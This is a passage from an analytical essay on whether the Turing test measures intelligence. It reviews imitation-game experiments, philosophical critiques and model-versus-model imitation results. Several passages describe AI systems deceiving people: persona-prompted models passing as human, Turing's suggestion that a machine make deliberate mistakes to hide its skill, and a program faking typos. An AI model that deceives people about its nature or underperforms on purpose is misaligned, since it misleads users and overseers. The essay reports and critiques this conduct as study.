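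These scores are low, but they are more informative about the test because many of the machines were simple by current standards. Judges labelled an early chatbot called Blenderbot as human 67 per cent of the time in conversations between two machines, compared with 64 per cent for people talking to each other. For the captions, Zhang and colleagues also compared human-likeness with standard accuracy scores, and higher accuracy did not go with greater human-likeness. One system, GIT, described pictures better than another, BLIP, but judges more often took BLIP's captions for a person's.

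The results changed when Zhang and colleagues let judges question a human and a machine live. The judges identified the machine, GPT-3.5, every time, even when the human player was trying to sound like a machine. GPT-3.5 was sometimes identifiable because it refused a question and stated that it was an AI program. A refusal to discuss violence doesn't measure how well a model reasons, but it was enough to lose this game. In 188 further trials, which used a LLaMA-3 model with its safeguards disabled, the judges made some mistakes.

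Speech is harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine speech systems of 2025 in English or Chinese. They asked 397 volunteers to listen to short dialogues and say whether the second speaker was human. The volunteers took the systems for human in 7 to 31 per cent of trials, depending on the system. They recognised real people 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. The researchers had removed recordings in which a system said what it was, so the systems' low rates had other causes.

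The systems followed the conversation and remembered what had been said nearly as well as people did. Raters marked them down for their regular rhythm, misplaced stress, flat emotion and lack of "um"s and audible breaths. Turing chose typewritten answers to keep a player's voice out of the contest, and these results suggest how much that choice still matters, because a listener can identify a machine by its breathing without learning anything about its thinking. But the recordings lasted only 20 to 60 seconds, and Li and colleagues collected them more than a year ago, so speech systems may have improved since.

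### Machines as judges

Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into two groups. It recognised machines more often than people did. For picture captions, it recognised 83 per cent of the machines' answers, compared with 46 per cent for human judges. In conversations, it recognised 67 per cent of the machines' sentences, although it was given only one sentence at a time, compared with 47 per cent for people who read the whole conversation.

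It found Blenderbot the easiest chatbot to detect, although people had found it the hardest. Blenderbot's sentences evidently had regularities that human readers overlooked. A machine can therefore pass as human to people in a test even though its writing differs statistically from theirs.

The classifier lost its advantage when it judged conversations by chatbots that were not in its training data, and did slightly worse than people. General-purpose models have also been unreliable judges without training for the task. Jones compared different kinds of judge and found that language models did significantly worse than people. Li and colleagues found the same with nine existing AI models, but then built a specialised judge that worked well by rating each recording on 18 features, such as rhythm and emotion. Someone who knows which system to look for can probably build a good detector, but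 it may fail against a new model or persona.

Jones also found that people who only read transcripts were about as accurate as interrogators who asked the questions themselves. This is surprising if live questioning is supposed to be the test's main strength. Perhaps most interrogators choose their questions poorly, which would fit the amount of small talk in the San Diego games. Zhang and colleagues' judges did far better in live conversations than with transcripts, but the two experiments used different machines, some of which said that they were machines.

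### Experts, longer games and prizes

Defenders of the test often say that untrained interrogators chatting for five minutes are not suited to answering Turing's question. Experimenters have begun to vary the interrogators' training and the length of the conversation, but seldom both at once.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about AI helps people identify machines. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and their self-reported knowledge of language models or how often they used chatbots. Li and colleagues found that the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time, and the least familiar 64 per cent. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognising machines' answers but no better at recognising people's. Knowledge of AI may help mainly when a machine's answers still have recognisable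 patterns, which a persona prompt is designed to remove. None of these trials had experts question a persona-prompted model live. In a related study with rock climbers, in which Segersven took part, a model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and training. Expertise in another subject may therefore be just as useful as expertise in AI.

Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and longer games, fixed at fifteen minutes. Interrogators and players exchanged nearly three times as many messages as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its 150 games, LLaMa-3.1 won 56 per cent, and ELIZA won 17 per cent. Both language models passed again, although GPT-5's lead over the humans was only just statistically significant.

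GPT-5's 59 per cent is well below the 76 per cent that GPT-4.5 scored with participants from the same website. The extra time could have helped the interrogators, or GPT-5 could have been worse at playing the character, and the experiment cannot separate the two. LLaMa-3.1, the same model in both experiments, fell from 65 to 56 per cent, but that drop could easily be chance. So there is weak evidence that longer games make it harder for a machine to pass as human, and good evidence that fifteen minutes is not enough for most people to identify the machine.

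The Finnish games lasted much longer, from 30 to 100 minutes, but participants spent some of that time answering questions and writing down their reasons, and half of them asked the players five questions or fewer. Interrogators probably got more evidence from the fifteen-minute games in San Diego. Nobody in these trials questioned a persona-prompted model intensively for an hour, or over several sessions on different days.

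Prizes for detection have been studied even less. Jones and Bergen did not pay interrogators for correct verdicts, and they list payment as something still to try. Li and colleagues gave points for accuracy and published a leaderboard, but they had no comparison group that played without points, so it is unknown whether the competition made listeners more careful. Training is a little better understood. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, and these judges improved only slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance. A few dozen practice trials with single answers may be too few, or may teach the wrong skill for a live conversation.

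The newest model in any of these trials was ChatGPT 5.2, which faced 36 interrogators. None of the strongest models of late 2026 has a published result in such a trial. They might not win more often than earlier models, since a model that reasons better can also sound more like an assistant, but they might write better personas for themselves. To find out, experimenters could give a current model only the basic prompt and test it against interrogators who know its habits, have several hours, and earn money for each correct verdict.

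## Why resembling a person is not the same as being intelligent

A language model that showed everything it knew would soon fail the standard test because it would not seem human, but this would not mean it lacked intelligence. A machine with little intelligence can also pass the test by copying things that people do badly. Turing's paper has a passage relevant to each problem.

### Turing needed only one success

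Turing called it a "very strong" objection that a thinking machine might be too unlike a person to play the game well. The objection did not undermine his purpose, because he wanted to know whether machines can think. One thinking machine that passed would show that they can, even if many others failed unfairly.

Most people now want to know which of many machines are intelligent, and how intelligent each one is. Unfair failures matter a great deal for this purpose. If an intelligent machine can fail the test because it doesn't resemble a person, a tester learns very little from seeing a machine fail.

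Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti nevertheless held in 2020 that an AI that does not pass the test cannot be intelligent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This is the reverse of Turing's position. The Encyclopedia describes the charge that the test is chauvinistic as beside the point, since Turing never said that only good conversationalists can think. It also suggests that, with good enough translators, any two intelligent beings could probably hold some kind of conversation. But holding a conversation is much easier than passing for a human. A visitor from another planet who discussed geometry through an interpreter would convince most people that it was intelligent without convincing anyone that it was human.

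### Mistakes on purpose

Turing expected a machine to hide its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic by making mistakes on purpose. In his sample dialogue, the hidden player gives a sum that is a hundred too low. This may be a deliberate mistake of that kind, because a person who forgot to carry from the tens to the hundreds would get the same answer. Turing adds that a mechanical fault would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake.

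A machine that knows the correct total of a sum, knows how people add, and chooses a plausible mistake is doing something cleverer than adding. But the interrogator sees only the wrong total. A machine that cannot add reliably might give the same answer and look just as human, and so might a program with a rule for dropping a carry now and then, which a programmer could write in a few minutes.

Hayes and Ford describe a Loebner Prize-winning program that sometimes "mistyped" a word, then backspaced and corrected it at human speed. The trick showed the programmer's cleverness rather than the program's. In the same contest, a human player lost votes because she wrote long, well-constructed, informative paragraphs, which led some judges to decide she was a machine. The program had gained by faking a lack of skill, and the persona that ChatGPT 5.2 wrote for the Finnish trial used the same strategy.

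Sterrett's answer is to use the original test, in which the man has something to hide as well.

### Hayes and Ford's case against the test

Hayes and Ford argue that the imitation game is the kind of experiment psychology students learn early not to design, one that succeeds by finding nothing. If the interrogator finds no difference between the players, there may be none, or he may have asked the wrong questions. To rule out the second explanation, we would have to specify which questions would expose an unintelligent machine, and that requires the account of intelligence that the game was supposed to make unnecessary.

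They also complain that the game recognises only complete success. A man who seemed unfeminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose, even if the rest was right. *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* makes a similar complaint, that the test is all or nothing if read as an operational definition. This overstates the problem, because win rates in the San Diego trial ranged from 21 to 73 per cent, so an experimenter can report degrees of success. But those rates measure how often a player fools people, and a player who is nearly right throughout may fool nobody.

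Hayes and Ford also argue that half the human population would fail the standard test, because the interrogator has to call one of the players a machine. That figure holds only if interrogators cannot tell the players apart at all, and against ELIZA, the humans lost less than a quarter of their games. Still, Hayes and Ford are right that every win for a machine in the three-player version is a loss for a human. Nobody has suggested that the people who lost to GPT-4.5 were not thinking, so losing should not count as evidence that a machine is not thinking either.

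Hayes and Ford mainly object to using the test as a goal for research, which they think leads to "an artificial con artist". Researchers who pursue this goal will also undervalue work that does not lead to a human-like machine. A machine with the mind of a dog would be a considerable achievement, and Hayes and Ford suggest putting one in a car, but it could not win an imitation game. Engineers had already built useful programs for narrow tasks. Critics called these programs brittle because they worked only on those tasks, but nobody criticizes a lawnmower for only cutting grass. Hayes and Ford think that a truly human-like program would be nearly useless because there are already plenty of people.

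### Seagulls, pigeons and aeroplanes

French's imagined Seagull Test also concerns unfair failures. To pass, a flying machine must be indistinguishable from a seagull on a radar screen. Two philosophers on an island adopt the test only after failing to define flying. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or as staying up, because clouds, smoke and balloons do. Wings and feathers don't define it either, because penguins have both.

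In the parable of the seagull test, an inventor complains that dipping in mid-air has nothing to do with flying. The philosophers who devised the test reply that they want certainty rather than an easy test, and that failing it proves nothing. The test correctly rejects bullets and soap bubbles, but it also rejects bats, beetles and albatrosses, and perhaps even seagulls from other islands.

The parable is less useful for explaining how a machine could pass the Turing test without being intelligent. Anything that really follows a seagull's path through the air is flying, so a pass on the island is hard to dispute. To produce a false pass, French would have to add a transmitter that draws a seagull's track on the radar screen without leaving the ground. Block and his critics argue about whether a machine in the Turing test is more like an aeroplane or the transmitter.

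The history of aviation supports the case against imitation as a goal. Inventors spent centuries trying to copy birds. According to Hayes and Ford, somebody patented a feather-covered flying suit around 1900, and a textbook on aeroplane design still recommended flapping wings in 1911. Engineers made progress when they split the problem into parts, such as lift, stability and power-to-weight ratio, and solved each by any means that worked. The Wright brothers used box kites and a launching catapult. Engineers also learned how an aerofoil works by experimenting with artificial wings, and only then could people see that a gull's wing is one.

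Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same comparison in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They point out that aeronautics succeeded once people studied aerodynamics and used wind tunnels, and that engineering texts do not define the field's goal as building machines that fly enough like pigeons to fool other pigeons.

The comparison with flight is weak because engineers can measure lift in newtons, while intelligence has no agreed unit. Hayes and Ford admit that copying birds made sense when nobody knew how they flew, because it could at least show which features mattered. Turing was in roughly that position in 1950, with one clear example of a thinking thing and no theory of how it thought. His proposal looks worse now mainly because people have found other ways to assess what machines can do.

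### No marks above the human level

One of those ways is to set hard problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from current theoretical physics. They estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. They doubt that any single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems. They gave the set to five AI systems, which could search the web and write programs but had no human help.

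OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of about $2.30. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27, and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Without web search, Astra still solved 46.

Suppose all five systems play the standard test and the interrogator asks each of them one of these problems. The human player, like almost everyone, has no idea how to begin, so each machine does best to say that it doesn't either. The test would then fail to distinguish Astra, which solved 49 of the problems, from GLM, which solved 21. The test can show a machine catching up with the human player, but any ability beyond that either stays hidden or counts against the machine. In chess, a program that can beat a good amateur and one that can beat the world champion would both have to play like the human player.

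The interrogator can also be wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers as errors. When the experts who had supplied those problems rechecked them, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct each time. An interrogator who judges by what people would say has no reason to recheck, so he would accept the expert's wrong answer and treat the correct one as a machine's mistake.

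The test also fails to measure intelligence below the human level. French points out that sparrows seem more intelligent than spiders, dogs than sparrows, and eight-year-old children than monkeys. A good test should put these roughly in order, but all the animals would score nothing in an imitation game. A recent article in *Science*, summarised in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test*, goes further and rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence that runs up to the human level and beyond. It proposes asking instead whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit the role people have in mind for it.

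### The best case for the test

Defenders of the test can accept nearly all of this. They never claimed that the test was a measuring instrument, and they can still hold that a pass means something. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) defends indistinguishability from people as a scientific criterion, which is very different from the ability to fool them.

In a 1985 essay, Dennett gave the best reason for thinking that passing the test would show intelligence. He compared the test with a rule of thumb for recognising a great city: on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sporting event, and eat French pike dumplings for lunch. These don't make a city great, but they are a quick test, because a city that offers all of them will almost certainly offer thousands of other things that nobody checked. Conversation is a similar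 test if the interrogator may ask anything. To explain a joke about a genie, for example, a player has to know about wishes, greed, grammar and what listeners expect. Dennett therefore thought that nothing could win the unrestricted game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things.

This answers the complaint that conversation is a narrow skill, provided that the interrogator goes beyond small talk.

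Dennett saw that his city test works only while no city is trying to pass it. A small town that wanted to be on his list of great cities could hire some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. *The flawed Turing test* makes the same point about machines using Campbell's law, which holds that people corrupt a measure once important decisions depend on it. The paper bets that the first machine to pass will be neither intelligent nor conscious, because its builders will have aimed at the test itself. An interrogator has some protection against this, since he can choose his questions on the spot and builders can't prepare for all of them in advance.

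A harder problem for Dennett is that his inference relies on knowing which abilities go together, and we know this mainly from observing people. A person who could solve 49 of the 50 physics problems would surely also know when to drop a hopeless problem and try an easier one like it. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that the AI systems they have worked with are not good at this, and that the systems dwell on details physicists find dull when asked to invent problems. If they are right, a few impressive answers are much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

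The philosopher James Moor defended the more modest view that a pass is inductive evidence, which later discoveries can outweigh. His example is a machine that passes and then turns out to have had a person operating it by remote control. The strength of such evidence follows from a standard rule of probability:

odds of intelligence after a pass = odds before × *P*(pass, if intelligent) / *P*(pass, if unintelligent).

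Suppose that a machine has an even chance of being intelligent before the test, and that intelligent machines pass 60 per cent of the time and unintelligent ones 1 per cent. A pass raises the odds that the machine is intelligent to 60 to 1. If unintelligent machines pass 40 per cent of the time, a pass raises the odds only to 3 to 2. In the first case, a machine that fails still has a nearly 30 per cent chance of being intelligent, so Turing was right to draw no firm conclusion from failure.

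On Moor's view, then, the test's value as evidence depends on how often unintelligent machines pass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such a machine might pass by luck, but that enough long games with expert players can make this as unlikely as one wishes. More games don't guard against a trick that works reliably, however. If a program fools people by making typing errors, it will keep fooling the same sort of interrogator, so experimenters have to change the questions to make it less likely to pass.

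*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argues that current language models have general intelligence if individual human beings do. According to Johnson's account for their university, they deny that general intelligence requires perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mind or a body. They rely on three levels of evidence instead of one decisive test. The first is passing the Turing test, along with basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. They find that the leading models have reached the first two.

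This is a strong argument about AI but only a mild endorsement of the Turing test, which Chen and colleagues place at the lowest level. The argument relies mostly on olympiad medals and doctoral problems, where a machine gains nothing by seeming human. Like Hayes and Ford in 1995, Chen and colleagues claim that intelligence need not follow a human pattern.

Critics of the claim that machines have human-level intelligence have mostly attacked the idea of intelligence behind it. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) objects that one must define intelligence and explain how to detect it before declaring that a machine has it. *Turing cycles* (2026) accuses the claim's proponents of sliding from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", which has its own associations. The demand for a definition would apply equally to people, whom everyone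 calls intelligent without one. But what passing the Turing test shows does depend on what intelligence means. Someone who means the ability to solve many kinds of problem can count a searching conversation as good evidence, while someone who means an inner grasp of meaning may not count it at all.

### Models that imitate one another

If comparison with humans limits the test, one remedy is to remove the humans. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, May 2026) does this with a game in which model B questions a hidden player, which is either another copy of B or model A instructed to imitate B. A passes against B if B can't identify the player more often than it would by guessing. The game has no fixed list of questions and can get harder as the models improve.

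Nine models played 2,160 games, with 40 for each pairing of the three strongest and 25 for every other pairing. A model's fooling score is the share of games in which it successfully imitated another model, and its detecting score is the share in which it judged correctly. The overall score is the average of the two.

| Model | Overall | Fooling | Detecting | Rank on the Artificial Analysis index |
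|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 9 |

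The last column comes from an index that combines ordinary benchmarks. The two rankings match except that two neighbouring pairs have swapped places, even though the imitation games used no benchmark questions. This supports Turing's idea that imitating an able mind takes ability.

However, the agreement depends a good deal on the detecting score, and the machine gets no credit for detection in Turing's game. DeepSeek V3.2 comes second on fooling alone, ahead of Gemini and both Claude models. The detecting scores are also peculiar. GPT-5.4 nearly always decided that it was talking to a different model, and it recognised a copy of itself in only 7 of 39 games. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised its own copies in 39 of 40 games, but GPT-5.4 fooled it in all 40 of their games.

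Style also mattered a lot in some pairings. Claude Opus 4.6 normally caught Qwen3, a much weaker model, in 24 of 25 games. When Mitropolsky and colleagues told Claude to ignore style and identity and judge by performance on real tasks, it caught Qwen3 in only 7 of 25. Telling it to set harder problems raised this to 15. Most other pairings changed less. The samples for individual pairings are small, and Mitropolsky and colleagues say the match with benchmarks does not show that their test measures general intelligence.

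The researchers also prove that a model can still fail the test unfairly when no humans take part. If every copy of B knows a password and begins by asking for it, a model that could imitate B in every other respect will fail because it doesn't know the password. It would pass perfectly if it could question a copy of B beforehand. When the researchers allowed such interviews, Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus became nearly impossible to detect, but some other imitations got worse, apparently because the imitators exaggerated a few habits of the copy they had questioned.

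### Jefferson's objection

All these arguments concern what a machine can do, whereas Jefferson had asked for consciousness, in the sense of having experiences such as pain or pleasure. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. A machine might pass every test of problem-solving without having any such experiences.

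Turing took Jefferson's objection as a denial that the imitation game was a valid test. In its most extreme form, he said, the objection implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same reasoning applies to other people. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. Instead of arguing about it endlessly, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected Jefferson to accept the test rather than become a solipsist.

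Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had a third choice. He could consistently doubt that a machine had feelings while believing that other people did. His belief about people rests partly on how they talk, and partly on the fact that they have brains and bodies like his own and cried when they were hurt long before they could speak. For a digital computer, he would have only the talk as evidence. He would still need to explain why a brain should be necessary.

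Turing said he did not wish to suggest there was "no mystery" about consciousness, but he thought nobody needed to solve that mystery before answering his question about the game.

The imitation game is an especially poor way to look for consciousness because it requires the machine to lie. The man in Turing's example claims to have nine-inch hair, and a machine in the standard test has to claim human experiences such as a childhood or a fear of the dentist. If the interrogator asks whether it minds being insulted, its best answer is whatever a person would say, whether or not it has feelings. A language model has also learned from millions of people's descriptions of their feelings, so it could describe grief convincingly even if it had never felt any. Asking it outside the game would remove the incentive to lie but not the effect of that training.

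Passing the test also does not establish moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for their own sake. Many people think moral status depends on the capacity to suffer, and a pass does not show whether the machine feels anything. Others connect moral status with reason or self-awareness. For them, a pass in a long and searching game might be some evidence, but only to the extent that it shows the machine has those capacities and is not just copying the way people talk about them. Failing the test does not rule out moral status either, since dogs and newborn babies would fail and most people think it matters how we treat them.
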